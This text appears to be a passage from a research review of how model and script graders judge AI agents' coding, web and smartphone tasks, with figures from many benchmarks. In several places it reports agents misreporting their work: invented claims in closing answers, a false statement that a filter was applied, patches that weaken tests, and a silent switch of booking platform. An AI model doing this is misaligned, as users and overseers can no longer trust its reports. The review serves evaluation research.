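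In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the AI-written pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

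METR uses this figure to correct for how strict and variable the maintainers were, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After the correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The gap doesn't mean that half of the patches miss a stated requirement, because it combines three reasons for rejection. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue, because it broke other code, or because of its quality, which includes style and the project's conventions. Only the first involves a requirement stated in the task. Almost every user would also insist that a patch not break other code, though the task doesn't say so, but many would accept code in an unusual style.

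The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

METR also checked whether the tests reject valid patches, using 31 patches that had failed them. The tests had rejected a valid patch for 1 of the 27 issues involved. On these projects, at least, SWE-bench's tests seem to accept invalid patches more often than they reject valid ones.

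### Reading the code or using the program

A model that reads code can check a requirement that no test covers. But it may pass a feature that is present in the code and doesn't work. For example, a page may contain a "save" button and a function with a suitable name, but the button won't save anything if it isn't connected to the function or if the function fails when it runs.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, measured this on websites that models had built from users' requests. For each of the 654 pairs of sites in their main dataset, experts decided which site was better or whether the two were equally good. Two experts who judged 100 pairs without a rubric agreed on only 65%. Li and colleagues therefore introduced rubric trees, which divide a request into its intention, the page's static quality and the page's dynamic behaviour, then subdivide these into yes-or-no checks.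 Agreement rose to 92% on 50 pairs when people wrote the trees. The experts judged the rest of the data using trees written by a model, and agreed on 89.7% of a final sample.

The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' preferences on 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for a human judge. But a preference between two sites doesn't show which requirements either site met. A separate set of 502 cases tests requirements individually. Each case has one task that a site should support and a label for whether it does. Two models judged the cases from the code alone, while UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates graphical interfaces, tried the task on the live site. The following rates are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Li and colleagues report.

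| Grader | Evidence | Unmet requirements passed | Met requirements failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 43.5% | 10.0% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 51.1% | 6.5% | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Live site | 18.8% | 29.7% | 75.1% |

The three graders are about equally accurate, but the code readers and the agent make opposite errors. The code readers pass about half of the features that don't work. The agent passes far fewer of these, but when it fails to navigate a site or misreads the result, it marks working features as broken. Each feature is a single requirement, so a code reader grading a request with several requirements has several chances to pass one that isn't met.

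Li and colleagues combined the two by accepting a dynamic requirement if either the code reader or the agent accepted it. Agreement with the experts rose by little more than a point. This rule passes every unmet requirement that either grader wrongly accepts. If both had to accept, at most 18.8% of the unmet requirements in the 502 cases would pass, but at least 29.7% of the met ones would fail. Which rule is better depends on whether it is worse to pass an unmet requirement or to fail a met one.

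*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a grader gains from access to the environment in which another agent worked. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web search, work with files and databases, and office software. None of the tasks requires a code patch, but the comparison is relevant because the same model graded the same runs both from the record alone and with added tools, such as those for searching the web, querying the database or inspecting the document as the agent had left it.

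Shi and colleagues report F1, which combines precision with the share of true successes that the grader passes. Access to the environment raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 75.1 from the record alone, so a stronger model can make up for some of the missing evidence.

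A lenient grader can have a good F1, and F1 alone doesn't show how many failed runs it passes. If half of the runs are successes, a grader that passes everything has an F1 of 66.7. Shi and colleagues kept similar numbers of successes and failures in the file and database tasks, where a run succeeds only if it meets every explicit requirement. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 67.3 on the database tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 72.7. Access to the database evidently didn't ensure that the grader checked every condition. Allowing the grader more steps helped in the areas they tested, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

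### Rubrics written from the repository

Running a large project can be slow and expensive because each one needs its own working installation. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, instead grade patches without running any code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an agent, explores the project's files and writes a rubric of what a correct patch would have to do. GPT-5 then reads each patch and answers yes or no for every item.

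The rubric has four groups of items. They cover whether the changes are small and in the right place, whether the patch meets the requirements in the issue, whether it avoids cheating (such as weakening the tests), and whether the code should behave correctly when it runs. Each item has a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3, from nice-to-have to must-have. With *s* = 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the score is

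S = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

The rubrics were tested on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model wrote 16 patches for each task, and one was chosen using the rubric score.

| Way of choosing the patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| A model's overall judgement of the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
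| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The figures are the share of tasks on which the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The rubric did better than the alternatives, including tests that a model wrote for the same purpose. But because success was measured by the hidden tests, this experiment can't show whether the rubric enforces requirements that those tests omit.

Raghavendra and colleagues examined that separately on 100 tasks, looking at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 labelled 54% of the failed rubric items as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It labelled the other 46% as redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so the 54% is only a rough indication of how many problems were real.

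The weighted score also allows a patch that misses a must-have item to score higher than one that meets every requirement. On a rubric of 16 items with a total weight of 32, a patch that fails one must-have item scores 29/32, or 0.91, while a patch that meets every requirement but fails two items of weight 2 about the size of the change scores 0.88. Such cases may well occur, because Raghavendra and colleagues found that patches which passed the hidden tests did lose points for changing more code than the rubric expected.

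### Correct code that graders reject

Some models that read code are not lenient. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short Python function and asked whether the function met it. They used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, and each task had one correct and one faulty version. A direct prompt asked only for a yes or no, while a fuller prompt also asked the model to explain any "no" and repair the code. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises.

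| Model | Faulty code passed, direct → full | Correct code rejected, direct → full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% → 0% | 26.2% → 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% → 5.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 6.1% | 57.3% → 84.1% |

With the direct prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct functions. Asking for an explanation and a repair made all five models stricter, perhaps because the request implies something needs repair. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic flaw that didn't exist, and in 14.1% it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

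This is the reverse of the pattern in WebDevJudge, where graders reading the code passed about half of the unmet requirements and rejected few of the met ones. The difference may be due to what was graded. A short function shows all its logic at once, so a model can check it line by line and report faults that aren't there. A website's feature depends on many parts working together, and a model that finds the relevant code may pass the feature without checking that they do. The faults also differ. Jin and Chen's faulty functions have bugs, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, in their only task, whereas a near miss on a larger request meets most of its requirements. Their results are strong evidence against treating all graders as lenient, but weaker evidence about how well graders enforce every part of a larger request.

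### Checks written by models

A model can also write checks that a program uses to grade each patch. The program applies the checks consistently, but if the model misunderstands a requirement, the check for that requirement is wrong for every patch.

A model can miss a requirement by copying a mistake from the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote formal specifications, which state what a program must do precisely enough for software to check the program against them. The models saw both the written requirement and an implementation, which was sometimes faulty. They wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty implementations. Among the false positives, specifications that copied the code's error outnumbered those that were merely too weak, and they made up 81.8% of GPT-5.5's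 false positives.

Models also write checks that are too narrow. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines checkers that agents wrote and tested on their own sample solutions. In a Django task, the checker limited where a fix could go, and the agent tested it only with correct fixes in the permitted places. The faulty samples didn't expose the problem either, because a faulty patch can break both a real requirement and the invented one, and the checker can then correctly reject the patch because of the invented requirement.

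Checks that wrongly reject valid work may be more common than lenient ones in new benchmarks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers of one coding suite, of which 24 rejected valid work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The developers had at first blamed the model for all but one of the discrepancies. But these figures count defects, and a single lenient check can pass many bad solutions. Benchmark developers also have more reason to investigate a surprising failure than a pass, so lenient checks can go unnoticed for longer.

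*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 security repairs, uses models to find both kinds of error. Panels of model graders judge the agents' repairs, and people review cases in which the panel and the program disagree. Based on these reviews, the developers added checks for incomplete repairs and replaced checks that had assumed the structure of one particular fix. Where the panel was wrong, they corrected its rubric instead. Only the program determines the final score.

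## How often do graders pass web and computer tasks that were not completed?

An agent that filters a product list or books a table on a live website leaves screenshots, a log of its clicks and a closing message. The site may have changed by the next day, whereas people can rerun the files a coding agent leaves behind. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by hosting copies of websites and checking the final state with a script, but live sites often have no fixed answer to check against.

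### WebVoyager: one verdict on all the screenshots

WebVoyager (He et al., 2024) is a set of tasks on 15 live websites with its own grader. The grader is a model that can read images, originally GPT-4V. It receives the task, the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and returns one verdict. It doesn't receive the agent's actions, and in long runs it gets only the last 30 screenshots by default. Rosset and colleagues report that in the original check on 300 tasks, the grader agreed with people 85.3% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

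WebVoyager's grader agreed with human labels less often on later agents. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had at least two people label every run of six agents. The grader agreed with these labels on 73.9% of runs when it used GPT-4o and on 78.7% when it used the reasoning model o4-mini. The main cause of disagreement was false passes. Agents' closing answers often contained invented claims, and the grader accepted them. Agreement also fell as runs got longer and produced more screenshots.

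Developers had reported success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, people judged that the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61.3% of the tasks, and that four of the six agents each completed about 30%. The grader accounts for only part of this gap, because WebVoyager's tasks are also easier. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

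### WebJudge: key points before the verdict

Xue and colleagues built a new grader, WebJudge. A model first lists the key points that the task states explicitly. For the shoe order, these would be the colour, size, price limit and delivery date. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those rated 3 or higher. A final model call receives the task, the key points, the agent's actions and the selected screenshots, and returns "success" or "failure".

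The prompt for that call tells the model to check every key point and to fail a run whose filters don't match the request exactly. But the model gives only one verdict for the whole task. It doesn't have to record a result for the delivery date, so it can list the date as a key point and then pass the run without checking the date.

WebJudge also does not receive the agent's final answer, so invented claims there can't affect its verdict, but it can't detect a wrong answer either. If the agent opens the right page and then reports the wrong price, WebJudge receives only the evidence that looks correct.

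WebJudge agreed with people on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. These figures don't separate false passes from false rejections, but the published success rates make it possible to do so. Let *A* be the share of runs on which the grader and people agree, *J* the success rate according to the grader and *H* the success rate according to people. False passes and false rejections together make up 1 − *A* of all runs, and the difference between them is *J* − *H*. The false positive rate is therefore

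(1 − *A* + *J* − *H*) / 2(1 − *H*).

| Agent | Success rate (people) | Failures passed, GPT-4o | Failures passed, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 14.4% | 8.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 20.5% | 4.8% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 16.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 37.1% | 17.2% |

With either model, WebJudge passed a larger share of failures from Operator, the strongest agent, than from any other agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found the same pattern across 15 evaluators. With GPT-4o, WebJudge passed more than a third of Operator's failures, even though it agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's runs.

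### AgentRewardBench: three in ten passes are wrong

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the usual reference for web graders. It collected 1,302 runs from agents based on four models, on five benchmarks, most of them hosted copies of websites or business software. Six experts labelled the runs, and where a second expert labelled the same runs, the two agreed 89.3% of the time. The most precise of the 12 graders tested, a GPT-4o grader that read a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so at least three in ten of the runs that each grader passed were failures.

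Precision is low partly because only 27% of the 1,302 runs succeeded, so even a modest rate of false passes produces many false passes for each real success. If the test runs have the same success rate as the full set, the GPT-4o grader passed about 14% of the failed runs and the least precise grader about 28%. The benchmarks' own scripts passed about 4% of the failed runs, but they also rejected 44% of the successful ones. One script rejected an answer that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, because the script required the park's name alone.

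Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that scripts had scored as failures on five benchmarks. In 10.7% of cases the agent had completed the task, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. Since they sampled only recorded failures, their audit can't show how many incomplete runs the scripts pass. AgentRewardBench gives some indication, because its experts rejected 16% of the runs that scripts had passed.

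Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of error made by a GPT-4o grader. In one, the grader misses a detail in the instruction and so fails to check one of the requirements. For example, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the grader wrote that the agent had bought it.

The grader also accepted false statements in the agent's reasoning. One agent opened the second item in the first row of a page, described it as the item in the second row, and passed. Another failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded. In the remaining type, the agent misused an action near the end. One agent found the driving time the user had asked for, then reported the task as impossible instead of giving it. The paper gives examples of each type but no counts.

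A grader based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% with no view of the page and only 64.5% with the final screenshot. It had the agent's reasoning and actions in both cases, which may explain why false statements in them had so much influence.

WebJudge later did better on the same collection, with a precision of 73.7% using GPT-4o and 82.0% using o4-mini. However, the o4-mini version was strict. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, it passed 33.3% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's attempts, while experts judged 55.1% successful.

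The expert labels may also be too lenient. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the experts had labelled as successes and judged 8 to be failures by their own guidelines. In one, the user wanted the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. A grader that passed this run would have been marked correct, so graders may pass more incomplete runs than these figures indicate.

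### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tried to reduce false passes with a longer procedure called the Universal Verifier.

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without access to the run. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.
2. The model scores the rubric using only the agent's text and actions.
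3. It rates every screenshot against every criterion and selects the most relevant ones for each. In the shoe order, the checkout page would rate high for delivery even if it were useless for checking the colour.
4. It extracts evidence from the selected screenshots and removes criteria whose condition never arose, such as a fallback for an item that was in stock.
5. It scores the rubric again with this evidence, and screenshots override anything the agent claimed. A difference between the two scorings can expose an invented claim.
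6. It searches the run for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate, such as an extra item in the cart.
7. It decides, in a separate call, whether the user's goal was achieved.

The rubric gives a process score, which is the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply. The last step gives a separate yes-or-no outcome, so partial credit doesn't automatically become a pass. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page may receive full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The model decides the outcome by making an overall judgement, guided by rules about which requirements a reasonable user would insist on, rather than by requiring every criterion to be met.

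The procedure took 65 model calls for one typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. Rating the screenshots took 47 of those calls, and a smaller model can do that part. *VeriCUA* (2026), whose grader gathers its own evidence with tools, also needs tens of calls per run.

### False passes on the same model

To test the Universal Verifier, its developers released CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs by Microsoft's Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled the other 106, which come from Online-Mind2Web tasks. These are the error rates for the outcome verdict.

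| Grader | Model | False positive rate, in-house | False positive rate, Browserbase | False negative rate, in-house | False negative rate, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

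The paper's abstract compares the Universal Verifier with the older graders on their older models, which makes the difference look larger than it is. When all three use GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier is still clearly better, with false positive rates of 0.01 on the in-house runs and 0.08 on the Browserbase runs. The two older graders have rates of 0.10 and 0.07 on the in-house runs and 0.28 and 0.26 on the Browserbase runs. Changing the model alone removed most of WebVoyager's false passes on the in-house runs and about half on the Browserbase runs.

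Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not its model. That holds for overall agreement with people, where kappa on the in-house runs with GPT-5.2 is 0.64 for the Universal Verifier, 0.43 for WebVoyager's grader and 0.33 for WebJudge. For false passes, the model matters at least as much. With GPT-4o for every step, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the failed in-house runs, not far below the 45% for WebVoyager's much simpler grader with the same model. Newer models weren't always stricter, as the false-pass rate was 5% with GPT-5 and 17% with GPT-5.1.

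The Universal Verifier passes few failed runs, but it also rejects about a third of the runs that people accept, so using it to select training data discards many good examples. On the Browserbase runs, the other two graders reject fewer successes even with GPT-5.2, but the published rates imply that this comparison includes only about 17 successful runs.

The in-house result is probably too favourable, because the developers improved the Universal Verifier over 32 experiments by comparing it with human labels on these same runs. The sample is also small. The published rates imply about 59 failed runs, and even a grader that passed none of them could have a true false positive rate of around 5%.

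### People also pass near misses

The Browserbase labels have a different problem, because annotators finalized them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. They first judged each run without it, then read its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. About 17% of the individual outcome judgements changed, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. The published rates imply that the number of runs labelled successful fell from about 29 to about 17.

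The Universal Verifier's false negative rate is 0.62 when measured against the labels annotators gave before seeing the verdict, about twice the figure in the table. Its false positive rate hardly changes, so it seldom passes a failed run under either set of labels. But the finding that it rejects only a third of successful runs depends on using the labels from after annotators saw the verdict.

The annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation, or they may have overlooked real failures at first. One annotator's comments support the second possibility in several cases. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator trusted the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In another, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the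 user. In a third, the agent recommended a provider for weekly house cleaning without confirming that it offered a weekly service.

Each of these runs looks methodical but misses one requirement, often at the last step. The annotator described filling in gaps with what was probably true. Almost every error rate in this field uses human labels as the standard, so if people overlook requirements in this way, a grader that overlooks them too will appear more accurate than it is.

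The choice of labels may also explain why WebJudge passed failed tasks at such different rates in two studies of the same benchmark. Using o4-mini, it passed 5% to 17% of each agent's failures as labeled by Xue and colleagues, and 40% of Fara-7B's failures as labeled by Browserbase. Xue and colleagues had people judge the actions and screenshots. Browserbase's annotators also judged what agents told the user, which WebJudge doesn't read. Fara-7B's failures may also be harder to detect, and the published results don't separate the two explanations.

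### Benchmark scores under a stricter grader

Rosset and colleagues also applied the Universal Verifier to nearly 3,000 runs on three benchmarks and compared its outcome verdicts with those of each benchmark's own grader.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, own grader | Success rate, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
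| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

These gaps overstate the leniency of the benchmarks' graders, because the Universal Verifier rejects many real successes. Its error rates were measured on the agent Fara-7B. If they also hold for that agent on WebVoyager, its true success rate there is roughly between 49% and 55%, compared with the Universal Verifier's 38% and the official 75%.

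The same correction fails for GPT-5 because it gives a WebVoyager success rate above 100%. The Universal Verifier must therefore reject a smaller share of GPT-5's successes than of Fara-7B's.

### Graders for smartphone tasks

The most thorough comparison of graders is for Android phones. Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs by four agents in 59 apps. Human labelers judged 492 of the runs successes and 439 failures. The researchers combined six grading methods with five models to make 30 graders, which were between 76.4% and 90.9% accurate. The graders' precision and recall imply that they passed between 6% and 40% of the failed runs.

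The most accurate method, also one of the simplest, gives a model the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots in order and asks for one verdict. The error rates below, calculated from the published figures, are for several methods that all use GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of required states, all must be met | 6% | 36% | 78.1% |
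| List of required states, 80% must be met | 15% | 23% | 81.2% |
| WebJudge, adapted to phones | 8% | 16% | 87.6% |
| Simple verdict, last screenshot only | 14% | 18% | 83.8% |
| Simple verdict, up to 48 screenshots | 14% | 5% | 90.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that elaborate methods don't reliably improve on the simple one, which is true for accuracy. WebJudge is three points less accurate than the simple method and uses 20 times as many tokens, but it passes little more than half as many failures. It may therefore be the better choice for keeping incomplete runs out of a training set.

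More screenshots mainly helped the simple method recognise successes. With GPT-5-mini, going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by seven points but left the false positive rate almost unchanged, so a grader can have the decisive screenshot and still pass a failed run. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the false positive rate did fall, from about 19% to 14%.

The first two rows of the table show the effect of requiring a run to meet every condition. In this method, taken from an earlier benchmark called A3, a model splits the task into states that the phone must reach, then checks each one. A run normally has to reach all of them to pass. Allowing it to miss up to a fifth makes the grader more accurate, because it rejects fewer successful runs, but it also passes more than twice as many failed ones.

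Combining methods involves a similar trade-off. If at least three of the six methods must pass a run, GPT-5-mini passes about 12% of failed runs and rejects 7% of successful ones. If at least five must pass it, the figures are about 4% and 33%.

The share of failures that pass also depends on the model used for grading. The grading method from SPA-Bench, another phone benchmark, passed about 15% of failures with GPT-5-mini and 40% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *iOSWorld* reports that its GPT-5.4 Mini grader agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs of iPhone tasks, but not what share of the failed runs the grader passed.

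### How many false passes are dropped clauses?

None of these benchmarks reports what share of all false passes involve a dropped clause. The closest figures still come from Wang and colleagues, for the phone runs that most methods misjudged. Two people independently classified a sample of 30 of these runs by cause and agreed on 29.

| Why the graders passed a failed run | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
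|---|---|---|
| Missed a constraint, such as "nearest" or "cheapest" | 27 | 5 |
| Accepted partial completion | 27 | 5 |
| Relied on a screen that looked right | 17 | 8 |
| Total | 71 | 18 |

The first two causes are dropped clauses by definition, and they account for 76% of these false passes with Qwen and 56% with GPT-5-mini. In one case of partial completion, an agent typed the right text under the right file name but never saved the note. The third cause overlaps with the others. In its main example, the task asked for the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London, and the agent reached the right results page but didn't identify the cheapest flight. That could equally count as a missed constraint, so the true share of dropped clauses may be higher.

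But errors that only one or two methods make may more often have other causes, such as a misread screenshot. The 18 cases with GPT-5-mini are also too few for a reliable percentage.

Other studies count the agents' mistakes rather than the graders'. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, such as a price range that didn't match the request. Rosset and colleagues classify failures under 24 codes, with separate ones for violated constraints, skipped steps and invented claims. In Fara-7B's runs on Online-Mind2Web, they found an average of 0.7 selection errors (which include violated constraints) and 0.9 invented or contradicted claims per run. These figures indicate what a grader has to catch, but neither study reports which mistakes the graders missed.

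Many failed runs come close to completion. In *iOSWorld*, the five leading models failed 422 runs. In 23% of these, or roughly 97, the agent stopped early after meeting at least two thirds of the criteria. On single-app tasks, where agents do best, the share was 48% of failures.

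## When do graders demand too much, and which requirements should be binding?

A grader's error rate depends on how someone has decided what counts as completing the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on the booking site Resy, at seven on Friday. The restaurant's Resy page won't load, so the agent books the same table for the same time on OpenTable, a competing site. If using Resy was a binding requirement, a grader that passes this run has failed to enforce it, but if it wasn't, a grader that fails the run is demanding too much.

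### The case for enforcing every clause

The user may have written the clause for a reason the grader has no access to, such as a voucher that only Resy accepts. If the grader may decide which clauses matter, its guess replaces the user's instruction. In a coding task described by Peng and colleagues, one criterion required all text shown to the user to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English text because the user's prompt was in English. Matching the user's language is usually sensible, but this criterion explicitly required Chinese.

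In professional work, one missed requirement can make a result useless. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool in which people mark each requirement as hard (the plan must never violate it) or soft (a preference). Six professionals who tried it relied mostly on hard rules, such as a budget of $3,500 or a ban on starting work before permits arrive. A renovation plan that breaks the permit rule fails, however well it handles the rest. In a separate study with general users, the tool repeatedly failed to check a single hard rule that one participant had set, and the participant called this a "deal breaker".

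WebJudge is strict about sorting as well as filters. Its final prompt, which *FocusMem* (2026) reproduces, requires the agent to use the site's sort function when the user wants the cheapest item. Read literally, this rule fails an agent that compares four listed prices and picks the lowest, even though the user didn't ask for a particular way of finding the item.

### The case for forgiving small misses

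A strict grader can reject work that any user would accept. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Among other problems, a grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and the task descriptions and ran the model in less restrictive software. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from fixing the strict grading.

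Anthropic also describes a flight-booking test that the same model failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the user. That case is less clear, because the airline also has an interest in how agents apply its policy.

Nobody asked for six decimal places, so someone who wants every stated clause enforced can also object to that grader. The two positions conflict when the user did state a clause and the agent missed it slightly or for a good reason, as with Resy.

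The U-Define study suggests that people want both hard rules and preferences. Participants found the tool less useful and less satisfying when it offered only hard rules than when it offered both. However, each hard check took about three minutes, and the delay may have caused some of the dissatisfaction. Five participants also changed a preference to a hard rule after seeing a plan that didn't meet it well enough, so users may not know which requirements should be binding until they see one broken.

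### The user's primary intent

Rosset and colleagues built the second position into the Universal Verifier. Its outcome label depends on the user's primary intent, which in the Resy example is to get a table. The OpenTable booking may pass because they assume the user is flexible about the platform "unless otherwise stated". But a run that meets every stated requirement fails if the agent adds a warranty the user didn't request. The verifier therefore waives some stated requirements and enforces an unstated one, that the agent shouldn't spend the user's money on extras.

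A user who writes "on Resy" has already stated the platform, and it isn't clear what more they would have to write to make the platform binding. The verifier's list of agent errors includes silently switching sources, so the same booking could pass on outcome and still be listed as an error in the diagnosis. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that users differ, and ask, for example, whether an answer about where NeurIPS 2025 takes place may leave out its secondary venue in Mexico City.

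Much of the verifier's development went into separating trivial faults from serious ones. Earlier versions failed runs for faults such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. An AI agent that Rosset and colleagues set to improve the prompts later added a rule that the grader must name a specific critical issue before failing a run that earns at least 95% of the rubric points. This discourages failing runs over trivial faults, but it also makes passing the default for some runs that miss a real requirement. For example, a run that misses only a deadline worth one point on a 20-point rubric scores exactly 95%.

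### Requirements the task never stated

Rosset and colleagues call rubric items that the task neither states nor needs "phantom criteria". In one of their tasks, the user wants a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite, and then songs on Spotify by any of the performers. An early rubric also offered one point each for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent supplied none of these, scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three phantom items, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

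The improved rubric still has this problem, since it specifies three to five song titles per artist, a number that doesn't appear in the request. Peng and colleagues' "requirement expansion" has the same effect at a later stage, when the grader adds a condition to a sound criterion.

Tests for code can contain phantom requirements too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description left open. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked extra functions that the description did not mention.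 One of these tasks described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

The audit covered tasks that models tended to fail, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task is sound, about 75 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 15%, are flawed.

Graders can fairly enforce some requirements that the prompt doesn't state. In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI counted a prompt as underspecified only if an engineer couldn't reasonably infer the missing requirement. Its investigators had access to each project's code, because nearby code and conventions often make clear what a short request leaves out.

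### Requirements that depend on a condition

Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable, no sensible run would buy both. The Universal Verifier writes its rubric without information about what was in stock, so it marks such criteria as conditional and later leaves out those that don't apply. An agent that bought ordinary blueberries when organic ones were in stock has failed.

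An error about the condition can change the result. In one example, a user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or to be told if no flights were available. The agent earned all 9 points for searching and checking availability, but only 1 of 4 for the seat price, so it scored 10 out of 13. If the verifier had wrongly concluded that there were no flights, it would have dropped the price criterion and given the agent 9 out of 9.

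A condition can also affect more than one clause. In a task from *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark in which users revise their goals, the user wants the cheapest refurbished iPad Air in blue and accepts Space Gray only if no blue one is listed. If the fallback applies, it changes both the required colour and the products among which the agent must find the cheapest. *DynaRev* therefore records a default, an alternative and a condition for each affected clause.

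Users often give no fallback, as in the Resy request. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that explain a conflict and offer an alternative from those that silently change the request. Being told about a change may matter more to the user than which platform the agent uses, because a user who knows about the switch can still cancel.

### Lists after "such as"

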